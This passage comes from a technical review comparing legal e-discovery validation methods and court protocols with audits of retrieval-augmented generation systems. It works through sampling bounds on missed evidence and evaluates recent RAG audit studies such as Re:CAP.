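Principle 6 is less persuasive as a reason to refuse validation altogether. Knowing the files best doesn't give a company an incentive to find damaging evidence, and its opponent can't judge the result without data that only the company has. The Uber court declined to write the principle into the protocol. The Singh court accepted the idea behind it but still required Express Scripts to show that its validation method was reasonable.

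Claims about cost also need evidence. Later in the Broiler Chicken litigation, the data company Agri Stats objected to searches that it said would cost $1.2 million to $1.7 million. ACEDS's *Broiler Chicken by the Numbers* notes that the company supplied no pricing data and didn't specify the quantity of documents. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert rejected Agri Stats's request for an exemption in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (Gilbert, 2018).

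A small, targeted disclosure can sometimes resolve a dispute with less work than a higher recall target. In a separate case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suspected that Uber was defining relevance too narrowly, because its reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents relevant. Uber replied that its search terms were broad. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused on July 2, 2026, to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the production deadline was 11 days away. But he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 unprivileged documents that its reviewers had marked not relevant when they first trained the software. A higher recall target wouldn't have addressed the FTC's concern, since Uber could have met the target using the same definition of relevance.

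Parties can also reuse validation work across cases. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2025), the insurer Cigna and its opponents agreed that Cigna could use one validation sample in two lawsuits. This avoids a second round of labelling, but the result is informative for both lawsuits only if the document requests in the two cases are similar.

### Protocols for generative AI review

Because a generative model works from written instructions, opponents have less reason to ask about training documents and more to ask about the prompts and the model version. Two decisions issued a week apart in the same federal district gave very different levels of access to this information.

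In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn used Relativity's aiR to make the final decisions on relevance, while people checked samples. On June 30, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler treated this as a form of technology-assisted review (TAR). Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that she allowed LinkedIn to cull documents by keyword before the AI review and refused to order it to disclose validation metrics unless the plaintiffs identified a specific deficiency in the documents they had received.

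The plaintiffs could meet that requirement if, for example, a witness mentioned an email that LinkedIn hadn't produced. They would struggle to meet it for documents that nobody outside LinkedIn knew about, which are the ones validation is most needed to detect. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* suggests that the outcome may depend on the protocol the parties agreed on, so a requesting party has good reason to negotiate access to the metrics before the review starts.

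Cost was part of the court's reasoning. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States early court approval for AI document review* (2026), the court found it unduly burdensome to run generative AI on many terabytes of unfiltered data. Prices may weaken that argument over time. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) reports that 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both services put generative AI review in a lower price band per document than on-site review by lawyers. But the survey had only 47 respondents, and the comparison is with lawyers, so it doesn't show that reviewing everything without a keyword filter would be affordable.

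*James v. Cerebras* produced a much more open protocol on July 7 because the parties agreed to it. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* lists its required disclosures, including the identity and version of each model, how the party chose the documents for AI review, and the prompts. Kelly Twigger, who hosts a podcast on such cases, said that, on reading the terms, "I thought I would never agree to any of this."

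The protocol's limit on missed documents is less demanding. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports a maximum elusion rate of 3%, estimated from a sample at 95% confidence. If 2% of the collection were relevant, a review that found no relevant documents could still meet that limit. An opponent may therefore find the elusion limit less useful than the prompts, which can reveal an overly narrow definition of relevance.

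Courts may also require a party to disclose the prompts it used to search the documents it received with AI. In a case against Shell, the Conservation Law Foundation's expert, Naomi Oreskes, used AI tools to choose which of Shell's documents to examine closely. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge considered the prompts part of her method and open to discovery. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a district judge later held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them. The decision concerns the disclosure rules for experts, so it doesn't settle what a producing party must reveal.

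Some new protocols still don't clearly cover generative AI. The Zelis agreement defines TAR as machine learning based on human reviewers' coding decisions. A model that follows written instructions arguably falls outside that definition. If it does, the agreement's samples and 70% recall threshold wouldn't apply to it. A judge could follow Beeler and treat it as TAR anyway, but the parties could avoid the argument by including generative AI in the definition.

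## What sampling can and cannot prove about missed evidence

Parties negotiate the sample sizes in court protocols, but probability theory limits what a sample of any given size can prove. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat legal review and RAG as the same problem because, in both, later stages can't recover relevant items that have already been excluded. The same mathematics makes an audit practical in only one of these settings.

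### Why labels on retrieved passages prove nothing about the rest

Suppose an auditor labels every passage that a retriever returned, and wants an upper limit on the number of relevant passages it missed. Without further assumptions, the only valid limit is the size of the entire excluded pool. The proof compares two possible collections:

1. In the first collection, every excluded passage is irrelevant, so the retriever missed nothing.
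2. In the second, every excluded passage is relevant. The retrieved passages and their labels are the same as in the first.
3. The auditor has labels only for the retrieved passages, so any calculation gives the same limit for both collections.
4. To be correct for the second collection, the limit must be at least the size of the excluded pool.
5. The auditor must therefore report the same limit for the first collection, where the true number of misses is zero.

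Requiring only 95% confidence barely helps, because the method must still give this useless limit at least 95% of the time. In the earlier county bridge example, the five favourable passages would look the same whether the files contained fourteen critical inspection notes or none.

The second collection is unrealistic because the passages in a company's files would not all bear on one question. Even so, ruling it out requires either labels from the excluded pool or an assumption about that pool, such as that relevant passages become rarer further down the ranking. That assumption is often reasonable, but it fails when the missed passages use different vocabulary from the question, as the inspection notes did.

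The proof also limits a newer kind of guarantee for RAG, based on conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a cutoff that keeps a chosen share of relevant items. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to filter retrieved text before the model reads it. If the search finds half of the relevant text and the filter keeps 90% of that, the model receives 45%. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a method that returns one set of passages supporting a claim and another refuting it. Each set has a guaranteed chance of including at least one valid passage, if the search retrieved one. Jenkins and Cardei note that no calibration can recover evidence the search missed, and that their system may still give a verdict without it.

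### What an empty sample proves

The auditor therefore has to label some excluded passages. Let p be the elusion rate. A random draw from the pool is irrelevant with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n draws are all irrelevant is (1 − p)^n. As p rises, an empty sample becomes less likely. Its probability reaches 5% when

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor labels a random sample of n unretrieved documents and finds none relevant, the upper limit on the elusion rate (the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant) is about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence. With 300 labels, the exact limit is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no relevant documents in the sample.

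| Upper limit on the elusion rate | Labels needed if none is relevant |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The formula assumes the auditor could draw the same passage twice. Sampling without repeats gives a slightly lower limit, so the formula's limit is conservative.

When samples are small, an upper limit on the number of missed relevant documents is much safer than a simple estimate. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes a search that finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. The search leaves 100,000 documents unretrieved, 3% of them relevant, and an evaluator samples 100 of the unretrieved documents. About one such sample in 21 contains nothing relevant, and the usual estimate of recall from that sample is 100%. The 95% upper limit from the same sample is 2.95%, or about 2,950 missed relevant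 documents. If the evaluator knows that the search found 1,000 relevant documents, this limit implies that recall is at least 25.3%. That is slightly too high, because a 95% limit can be wrong for up to 5% of samples, and it is wrong for this one.

Webber also points out that simple estimates give evaluators an incentive to sample less, since a smaller sample is less likely to contain a missed document. Using an upper limit removes that incentive. When a sample contains no missed documents, cutting its size from 300 documents to 30 raises the limit from 1% to 9.5%.

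### How many labels an audit needs

A limit of 1% can mean a few missed items or a hundred thousand, depending on the size of the pool. To rule out m or more misses among N₀ excluded items at 95% confidence, it is enough to label

N₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

randomly chosen items and find none relevant. For all but the smallest values of m, this is about 3 × N₀ ÷ m.

| | Legal review | One question to a RAG system |
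|---|---|---|
| Excluded items (N₀) | 4,000,000 documents | 10,000,000 passages |
| Misses to rule out (m) | 40,000 | 10 |
| Misses as a share of the pool | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Labels that are enough | 300 | 2.6 million |
| Minimum for any method | 95 | 950,000 |

At the Redgrave reviewers' pace of about 40 documents an hour, one person would need about a day to label 300 passages and 32 years to label 2.6 million. Passages are shorter than most legal documents, so labeling them should go faster, but not by enough to make the larger audit practical.

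The main difference is how rare the misses are, not the size of the collection. About 300 labels would also rule out a 1% elusion rate in a pool of 400 million documents. A legal team that has found 160,000 relevant documents can miss almost 40,000 more and still have 80% recall, but a retriever that returns ten relevant passages and misses nine has only 53% recall.

Even if a sample rules out ten missed passages, retrieval may still have missed one that would change the answer. To rule out a single miss with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to label 95% of the pool, because one relevant passage in a random position has a 5% chance of being in the unlabeled 5%.

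The last row of the table comes from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's main theorem, which shows that a cleverer method can't do much better than a random sample. Suppose the excluded pool contains nothing relevant, and an auditor labels T passages on average before passing the system. Now suppose the same pool has m relevant passages in random positions. The chance that the auditor finds any of them is at most T × m ÷ N₀. If the auditor finds none, the labels are the same as before, and the auditor wrongly passes the system.

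An auditor who always passes a perfect system, and who wrongly passes one with m misses at most 5% of the time, therefore needs a T × m ÷ N₀ of at least 0.95. This gives

T ≥ 0.95 × N₀ ÷ m

The theorem covers auditors who use earlier labels to decide what to label next, and those who also label every retrieved passage. A simple random sample needs only about three times this minimum. Relaxing the standard doesn't help much, because an auditor willing to fail a perfect system half the time would still need 450,000 labels for the RAG question.

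The theorem applies to guarantees that hold no matter where in the pool the missed evidence is. An auditor can reduce the work by assuming that part of the pool is irrelevant and sampling only the rest, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

### Many questions or one

An operator could instead sample question-passage pairs across many questions. With 1,000 questions and 10 million excluded passages for each, there are 10 billion excluded pairs to sample from. If the operator labels 3 million random pairs and finds none relevant, they can be 95% confident that the average number of misses per question is below ten. This takes only slightly more work than auditing one question by itself.

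But the guarantee covers only the average. If the retriever missed nothing on 990 questions and missed 999 relevant passages on each of the other ten, the average would still be 9.99 misses per question. The sample includes only about 3,000 passages for any one question, so even if they are all irrelevant, the upper limit for that question is about 10,000 misses.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for everyone under 25. Earlier researchers had proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful predictions for every individual. Barber and colleagues show that a guarantee for every sizeable subgroup also requires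 very wide prediction ranges. Retrieval differs in that an auditor can certify a single question by labelling enough of the passages excluded for it. For questions that users haven't asked yet, however, the auditor can only certify average performance.

The share of relevant evidence kept can vary widely between questions. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, a fixed similarity cutoff kept an average of 76% of the relevant snippets, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions. For a question one standard deviation below average, it kept 56%. These figures count only snippets that the search had retrieved.

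### From missed items to recall

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the share of the whole collection that is both relevant and excluded the missed mass. Converting it to recall requires the collection's richness:

missed mass = excluded share of the collection × elusion rate

recall = 1 − missed mass ÷ richness

Suppose an audit shows that the relevant documents a search missed make up at most 0.5% of the collection. Recall is then at least 95% if 10% of the collection is relevant, but could be as low as 50% if only 1% is relevant.

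When the richness is unknown, an auditor can use a two-pool design, which samples both sides of the filter. The excluded sample gives an upper limit on the relevant items missed, and the included sample gives a lower limit on those found. Combining them gives a lower limit on recall:

recall ≥ lower limit on found ÷ (lower limit on found + upper limit on missed)

In the paper's worked example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review and excludes the other 70,000. The auditor labels 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, which implies with 97.5% confidence that at least 4,983 of the 30,000 are relevant. The auditor also labels 300 of the excluded sentences to calculate a second limit at 97.5% confidence. The combined confidence that both limits are correct is at least 95%.

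| Relevant in the excluded sample | Upper limit on missed sentences | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 853 | 85% |
| 1 | 1,287 | 79% |
| 2 | 1,668 | 75% |

Finding one relevant sentence in the sample of excluded sentences lowers the guaranteed recall by about six points. An auditor with an 80% target would pass the filter if the sample contained no relevant sentences, but fail it if it contained one.

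For a single RAG question, an auditor can label all ten retrieved passages but can only sample the 10 million excluded ones. Suppose all ten are relevant and a random sample of 300 excluded passages contains no relevant ones. At 95% confidence, the system could still have missed about 99,000 relevant passages, so recall could be as low as 0.01%.

Another design starts with a random sample of relevant passages and checks how many of them the retriever returns. If it returns all 14 in a sample, recall is at least 80%, by the same calculation as in Lewis and colleagues' stopping rule for legal review. This measures recall directly, but the sample can't be drawn from passages the retriever itself found, because those overrepresent what it is good at finding. Labeling randomly drawn passages avoids this bias but is slow. If 20 passages in 10 million are relevant, finding 14 of them takes about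 7 million labels.

### Why labels used to improve a retriever can't certify it

All these guarantees require the operator to freeze the system before anyone examines the audit labels. Suppose an auditor labels 300 excluded passages and finds three relevant ones, all of which mention "treated spans". The developer adds that phrase to the retriever's synonyms so that it finds all three. The rest of the sample contains no misses, which would normally imply an elusion rate of at most about 1%. But the developer chose the change because it fixed those three passages. The retriever still misses relevant passages that use other terms as often as before, and the old sample can't reveal them.

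Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how large this error can be. They generated 10,000 variables of random noise and assigned labels at random, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. They selected 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both the training data and a separate test set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set because they had used that set to choose the variables.

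The bias that Lewis and colleagues found in stopping rules has the same cause. In their simplest example, a team aims for 50% recall and stops as soon as it has found half of a random sample of relevant documents. With a sample of ten, its actual recall averages about 45%.

The simplest remedy is to draw a new random sample after every change, which is practical when a sample needs 300 labels but not when it needs 2.6 million. Dwork and colleagues designed a way to reuse one sample safely by giving the developer only limited, noisy information about it. Telling the developer only whether the system passed doesn't give the same protection, since Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that even this result carries information about where the misses are.

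An operator can still choose between versions of a system if it lists them in advance. To certify ten versions together, the auditor divides the 5% risk of error equally among them, which raises the number of labels each version needs for a 1% limit from 299 to 528.

If the versions differ only in how many passages they return, the operator can avoid that penalty. Suppose the choices are the top 10, 20 or 50 passages, and the operator fixes the acceptable number of misses beforehand. The auditor tests the top 50 first, then moves to smaller cutoffs until one fails, and the operator uses the last one that passed. Each test can use the full 5% because a smaller cutoff never has fewer misses than a larger one. The operator can end up with a cutoff that misses too much only if the first such cutoff tested passes by mistake.

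### When the guarantee fails

A certificate covers one version of a system. A new embedding model, chunk size or cutoff changes what the retriever excludes, and so does adding documents to the index. If a language model rewrites each question before the search, an audit of one run's results doesn't certify the next run.

The sample must also be random, which requires a full list of the excluded items. To apply the result to future questions, the operator needs a random sample of the kind of questions users will ask. Jenkins and Cardei's guarantee has a similar requirement, and when they tested it on claims from a different source, coverage was up to 12.7 percentage points below the target.

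Finally, the basic results assume that every label is correct. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari relax this for the limit on misses. If an assessor recognizes each relevant item with probability at least s, then

corrected limit = original limit ÷ s

If s were 0.66, about the share of the expert's relevant documents that the Redgrave reviewers accepted, an empty sample of 300 would give a limit of 1.5% instead of 1%. But s has to be a minimum that holds for every relevant item, not an average. An assessor who doesn't know that "treated spans" refers to sealed bridge decks might reject all fourteen inspection notes. Then s would be zero for those notes, and the correction would give no useful limit.

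Wrongly marking irrelevant passages as relevant is the safer error in this calculation, because it only raises the limit. But when relevant passages are very rare, this error can make the audit useless. An assessor who wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant passages would mark about 26,000 of the 2.6 million passages in the RAG example as relevant. Unless someone rechecked those labels, the limit would be about 1% of the pool, or 100,000 misses.

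Using a language model as the assessor makes millions of labels more affordable, but may also increase this kind of error. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study based on a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, found that language models were biased towards marking documents relevant, and concluded that they were inadequate for comparing search systems by recall in the top ten results. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines the same bias.

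In a two-pool audit, overrating can make a system look better than it is. If the assessor wrongly accepts irrelevant items in the included sample, the estimated number of relevant items found will be too high, and the guaranteed recall may be too. Knowing s doesn't correct this, so the auditor also needs an upper bound on how often the assessor accepts irrelevant items, or a second reviewer to settle the doubtful labels.

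## Tests of audits built for retrieval-augmented systems

Most audits built for RAG either look for examples of missed evidence or test whether changing the evidence changes the answer. Both are easier than proving that a search missed fewer than ten relevant passages, which can take millions of labels.

### How Re:CAP looks for gaps

Joshi and colleagues designed Re:CAP as an audit of the first kind. It runs on top of an existing RAG system and needs no labelled documents. In their central-bank example, the research assistant had read only the policy statement and the lead news story, and had missed documents such as the recorded dissents. An audit of its answer would go as follows:

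1. The system answers the question as usual.
2. A language model lists the topics in the answer, such as the new interest rate. It adds topics that the retrieved documents cover but the answer omits, so the audit doesn't blame the retriever for the answering model's omissions. It also notes names, numbers and dates from the question and answer.
3. The model writes five questions about topics that seem to be missing, such as "Who voted against the March decision?" Each must repeat one of the names, numbers or dates.
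4. The system's own retriever fetches up to 50 documents for each question, and the audit drops any it has already seen.
5. A judge model compares each remaining document with the topic list. Minutes that record the dissents would introduce a new topic, which counts as a gap and joins the list.
6. The audit repeats steps 3 to 5 until a round finds nothing new, or until it reaches three rounds or 50 topics.

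In a real run, a user typed "idr news", meaning news about the Indonesian rupiah. The first answer covered five topics, including Bank Indonesia's monetary policy and forecasts for 2026. The first round of the audit added five more, such as the effect of a weaker rupiah on property developers' debts. The second round found no more, so the audit stopped.

### What Re:CAP found

The first test used 100 questions from MuSiQue that each require two to four facts. Re:CAP found 90% of the relevant passages after looking at an average of 238 documents per question. An ordinary search with the same blend of keywords and embeddings found 77% in its top 500, and a search with a stronger embedding model found 85%. These questions favor repeated searching, because searching for the second fact often requires knowing the first.

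TREC-COVID, a collection of biomedical papers with about 493 relevant documents per question, is more like open-ended research. Of the relevant documents Re:CAP found, 21.2% did not appear in any of three deeper searches, which took the top 500 results from keyword, embedding and blended search. But Re:CAP's recall was only 22%, compared with 24% for the top 500 keyword results and 33% for the top 1,000.

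Three JPMorgan employees then read 123 relevant documents that Re:CAP had found and all three ordinary searches had missed. They judged, by majority vote, that 78.9% contained a relevant fact absent from the original answer. This criterion is easy to meet for TREC-COVID, where the answer drew on ten documents and hundreds more were relevant. Joshi and colleagues didn't generate new answers with the added documents, so the result doesn't show whether any conclusion would have changed.

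In another test, they deleted relevant passages from the first results for 91 MuSiQue questions, and Re:CAP recovered at least 98% of the deleted passages. These were easy to recover because the retriever had already ranked them in its top ten for the original question.

The production test covered 200 questions on each of two live systems, which held about 123 million and 70 million passages. More than three-quarters of the topics on the final lists came from the follow-up searches. The employees also read 180 documents that the judge had marked as filling a gap and found that 73.9% added information, so about a quarter were false alarms.

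New information may also leave the main answer unchanged. One system, when asked why Tyler Technologies' share price had fallen, cited government budget cuts, disappointing earnings and analysts' downgrades, among other causes. The audit added a share buyback and an acquisition. Both are useful background, but neither is an obvious cause of the fall.

Auditing one question takes 250 to 500 model calls, which cost $0.59 to $2.05 on the benchmarks and a median of about $1.70 to $1.80 on the live systems, where one long question cost $24.86. Joshi and colleagues recommend auditing only a sample of questions before changing the index or retriever. Using a smaller model for the audit cut the cost by 78% on one benchmark and lowered recall by only half a point.

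### What Re:CAP can't establish

Without labels for live questions, operators would have to rely on the number of gaps, which is a weak signal. On MuSiQue, Re:CAP found 4.0 to 4.2 gaps per question with keyword search and 3.6 to 4.0 with the better blended search. The averages differ by 0.28, only 1.5 times the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same audit.

The other signal is the gap rate, which is the number of gaps divided by the total number of topics. It varies less between runs, but the live figures are inconsistent. On one system, 189 of the 200 questions reportedly had a gap rate of 100%, which would mean their original answers contributed no topics. But the paper attributes 1,101 topics to the original answers, and the other 11 questions could account for at most 550 of them under the 50-topic limit.

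Neither signal gives an upper limit on the number of missed documents, even when the audit finds no gaps. Setting that limit would require labels from a random sample of the excluded pool, but Re:CAP judges only the documents its follow-up questions retrieve.

Re:CAP also searches with the retriever under audit, so it misses any passage that the retriever ranks too low on every follow-up question. A mistake in the first answer can also misdirect those questions. In one test, the answering model wrongly named Toma Caragiu as the star of a film. The sampled follow-up questions were all about him, and the audit never found the passage about Zoe Kazan.

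Re:CAP's biggest weakness on disputed questions is how it treats disagreement. The audit discards documents that its judge labels "contradictory", along with irrelevant ones, and it counts a document on a topic already listed as extra evidence, not as a gap. In the bridge example, the answer already covers whether sealant extends the life of a deck. Even if a follow-up search found the fourteen critical inspection notes, the judge could label them redundant or contradictory, and the audit would report no gap. Listing contradictory documents separately would be a small change that would make the audit much more useful for finding one-sided answers.

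### Comparing several retrievers

A second retriever can reach documents that the first can't. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) lists comparing two retrieval methods as one way to estimate the total number of relevant documents. This approach, called capture–recapture, also serves to estimate the size of animal populations. If the retrievers find n₁ and n₂ relevant documents, and m documents appear in both sets, then

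estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If one retriever finds 20 relevant documents, the other finds 15 and they share 10, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. This assumes that the second retriever is no more likely to find a document the first found than any other relevant document. In practice, both tend to find the easy documents, which makes the estimate too low. If two retrievers returned the same five favourable passages about bridge sealant, the estimate would be 5 × 5 ÷ 5 = 5, which implies perfect recall even though both had missed fourteen notes.

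Comparing retrievers can also show whether better retrieval changes the answers. *AuditKIT* includes a six-question demonstration with two keyword methods and one answering model. One method returned 75% of the relevant paragraphs in its top three results and the other returned 58%, but the model answered a third of the questions correctly with either method. Six questions are too few to show how often such differences in retrieval matter.

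The required answer format can also affect the comparison. *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?* (2026) describes an audit that compares keyword search with reranking and varies only the answer format. Du's results in *Forensic Paired Auditing of Multi-Hop Retrieval with Pair-ID* (2026) support this concern. When Du rescored one model's replies to 98 yes-or-no questions by extracting the "yes" or "no" at the start, 68 more replies counted as correct.

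### Removing and adding documents

A removal audit deletes a retrieved document and runs the system again. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed, replaced or duplicated one of the top five passages at a time. Removing or replacing a passage made answers substantially less accurate, while duplicating one usually made little difference. When a question depended on two passages, removing both did far more harm than removing either one. An audit that removes one passage at a time can therefore understate the importance of both passages.

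Removing documents tests only the documents that the search found. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who deleted documents from an agent's searches, also excluded questions if the needed articles were outside the top 50 results of an initial search. But their data suggest how missing a document could make later searches worse. Names that helped distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents.

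Du tested the effect of missing evidence more directly by supplying it for 600 wrongly answered questions, using benchmark labels to identify what the search had missed. This corrected 197 of the answers (33%). Adding unrelated text of the same length did 30.5 points worse, so the content of the evidence explains the improvement.

Some wrong answers became correct only when Du both added missing evidence and removed other passages. Asked where the creator of the show *Call for Help* works, the model answered "LockerGnome" both before and after Du added the missing evidence. Removing other passages alone produced "TechTV", and making both changes produced the correct answer, "TWiT.tv". In the full experiment, 89 of the 1,190 wrong answers needed both changes. No combination helped in 769 cases, so recovering missed evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

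These experiments depend on labels that live systems lack. On a separate set of 512 questions, using labels to make both changes raised one small model's accuracy by 28.7 points, but using a relevance model instead raised it by only 5.1 points.

### Consistency audits

In a consistency audit, the operator changes the conditions and checks whether the answers agree. Disagreement is a useful warning. But a retriever that misses the same relevant documents every time can lead to the same wrong answer, so agreement isn't evidence of good recall.

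Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, tested what happens when an index grows. The experiment used 400 questions and an index of web pages that grew from one section to seven. The system answered each question twice with each version, which made it possible to subtract ordinary variation:

excess change = disagreement between versions − disagreement within a version

The excess change was about 10 percentage points (21.1% − 10.9%). Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because some answers improved while others got worse, and a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy. For 40 questions, the system gave one answer both times with the small index and a different one both times with the large index. When asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it switched from the Devastator to the Executor, which is a different ship. On a second set of 200 questions, the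 excess change was only 2.1 points.

An operator who knows which sources a system should consult can test it on each one separately. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) had a system answer patients' questions from each of 102 transplant handbooks. One center recommended starting exercise six weeks after a transplant, and another recommended starting after eight to twelve weeks. A system that retrieved only one handbook could give either answer without mentioning the other.

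The share of handbooks that seemed not to address a question was 13.6 percentage points lower than in an earlier version. Some of the earlier version's apparent omissions were probably retrieval failures, though the researchers had also switched to a larger model. The method needs a manageable number of sources, since comparing 102 answers to a single question takes 5,151 pairwise comparisons.

In *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, González and Díaz (2026) looked for contradictions in the collection, the retrieved text and the answer. They planted errors in small collections and found that a correct answer can hide a conflict in the retrieved text. For example, one answer correctly gave the height of the mountain Aconcagua as 6,961 metres, but another retrieved passage gave 6,400.

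González and Díaz's check of the collection turns each document into simple facts, such as a mountain's height, and flags facts that differ between documents. It covers documents that the retriever didn't return, so an operator could use it to find any that contradict an answer. They didn't test that use, which would work better for dates and measurements than for arguments.

Rewording a question can change whether a system searches. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested models that decide whether to retrieve documents. When people reworded questions without changing their meaning, one model's decision changed in up to 55% of cases.

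### Source-risk records

Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose recording whether a source has a stake in the question. A reviewer rates each retrieved page from 0 to 1 on its material interest, one-sided advocacy, lack of disclosure and apparent independence. The score is

source risk = (interest × advocacy × lack of disclosure × apparent independence)^(1/4)

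A vendor's product comparison rated 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.71. If the vendor fully disclosed its interest, the third rating and the whole score would drop to zero, no matter how one-sided the page was. The score is therefore a better measure of hidden interests than of slanted evidence.

Depending on the assessment, the system can use the page, add a note about the source's interest, withhold the page or send it for review. In a pilot, 72 of the 186 pages that reviewers could rate scored at least 0.5. Withholding them left about 62% of the evidence when higher-ranked pages were given more weight. Only one person rated each page, and the study generated no answers, so it doesn't show whether the filter makes answers more balanced.

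The record is the most useful part for a later audit. It would keep the used and withheld pages, their original ranks and the reason for each decision. An auditor could then see whether the filter had removed the only support for a claim, but not what the retriever had missed before the filter ran.

### Choosing an audit

| Audit | Detects missing evidence | Measures the amount | Shows an effect on the answer |
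|---|---|---|---|
| Re:CAP | Yes, by finding examples | No | No |
| Capture–recapture | Estimates that some exists | Roughly, and often too low | No |
| Two retrievers (*AuditKIT*) | Only with labels | Only with labels | Yes |
| Removing documents (Jain and Vedam; Mukhopadhyay and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Adding missed evidence (Du) | Only with labels | Only with labels | Yes |
| Comparing index versions (Ning and Li) | No | No | Yes |
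| Answering from each source (Li and colleagues) | Yes, within known sources | No | Yes |
| Contradiction checks (González and Díaz) | Possibly, but untested | No | No |
| Rewording questions (*How You Ask Matters!*) | No | No | Yes |
| Source-risk records (Zhou, Qian and colleagues) | Only pages the filter withheld | Only for withheld pages | No |

An operator could combine two of these methods by asking the model the same question several times with and without the documents that Re:CAP finds, then subtracting ordinary variation, as Ning and Li do. This would show whether the missed evidence changes the conclusion. None of these studies tested that combination, and the operator would still not know how much evidence remains undiscovered.

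## Which review methods transfer to retrieval-augmented models

Legal review has methods for estimating how much a search missed, which most audits built for RAG lack. Lawyers developed these methods for a setting that differs from RAG in several ways, and some transfer better than others.

### How the two settings differ

A legal team usually searches for documents that answer one set of requests, so it can justify weeks of validation. A RAG system may answer thousands of questions a day, each with its own relevant passages, so a relevance label made for one question rarely helps with another.

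A legal team can also freeze its collection before testing the search, whereas a company's index changes whenever someone adds a file. These changes make old labels unreliable, and a better retriever makes the problem worse. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested a common shortcut that counts a search as failed if it returns none of the passages already labelled relevant. They used four retrievers, each returning five passages per question. A model judge found that the returned passages contained the answer in 28% of these supposed failures with the weakest retriever and 72% with the strongest. An operator who reused old labels could therefore mistake an improvement for a loss of recall.

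A RAG question may also have far fewer relevant documents than a large lawsuit, perhaps ten instead of thousands. Misses are then rarer, so they are much harder to rule out by sampling.

Recall is a less direct measure of harm in RAG than in a lawsuit. A party to a lawsuit hands over the documents themselves, so every missed document is an omission. A RAG system uses documents to write an answer, and missing nine copies of a memo may not affect that answer, while missing one correction could reverse it. An auditor can check the effect by adding the missed passages and running the system again, which lawyers can't do.

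Finally, a litigant can ask a judge to order a test, but someone who reads an assistant's answer usually has no such right and often can't find out which passages the system considered.

### Which methods work

| Legal method | Verdict for RAG | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Recall sampling | Transfers with changes | Test questions about a small, fully labelled part of the collection |
| Elusion test | Fails for a single question | Files and chunks lost before the search |
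| Stratified validation | Transfers with changes | Passages that other retrievers find, labelled as a separate group |
| Blind assessment | Transfers | Human and model assessors |
| Stopping rules | Transfer with changes | Tests with a hidden set of relevant passages |
| End-to-end recall | Transfers with changes | Tracing known passages through every stage |
| Negotiated protocols | Transfer with changes | Cases where someone can refuse or inspect the system |

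Recall sampling needs a random set of relevant passages, and assembling one for a single RAG question could take millions of labels. *ABCD-LINK* (2025) used a method that required less labelling in a related task, finding links between passages in different documents. People had checked only the links that software suggested, so their labels couldn't show what the software had missed. The researchers labelled every link in about 10% of two datasets, which gave them 102 and 80 links for measuring recall.

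A RAG operator could do the same with the files of one completed project, labelling every passage for a set of questions about that project. The retriever should still search the full index, because a passage is more likely to rank in the top k when the index is small. The measured recall applies only to similar questions and files.

An elusion test gives little assurance even when relevant items are fairly common. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) used a classifier and a language model to select 14,767 papers on AI benchmarks from about 1.15 million. For the elusion test, a reviewer who couldn't see the pipeline's decisions checked 200 of the 980,323 papers that the first filter had rejected, and found none that qualified. At 95% confidence, that filter could still have rejected about 14,600 qualifying papers, nearly as many as the pipeline selected, so recall could be as low as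 50%. For a RAG question with ten relevant passages, the same sample would be almost uninformative.

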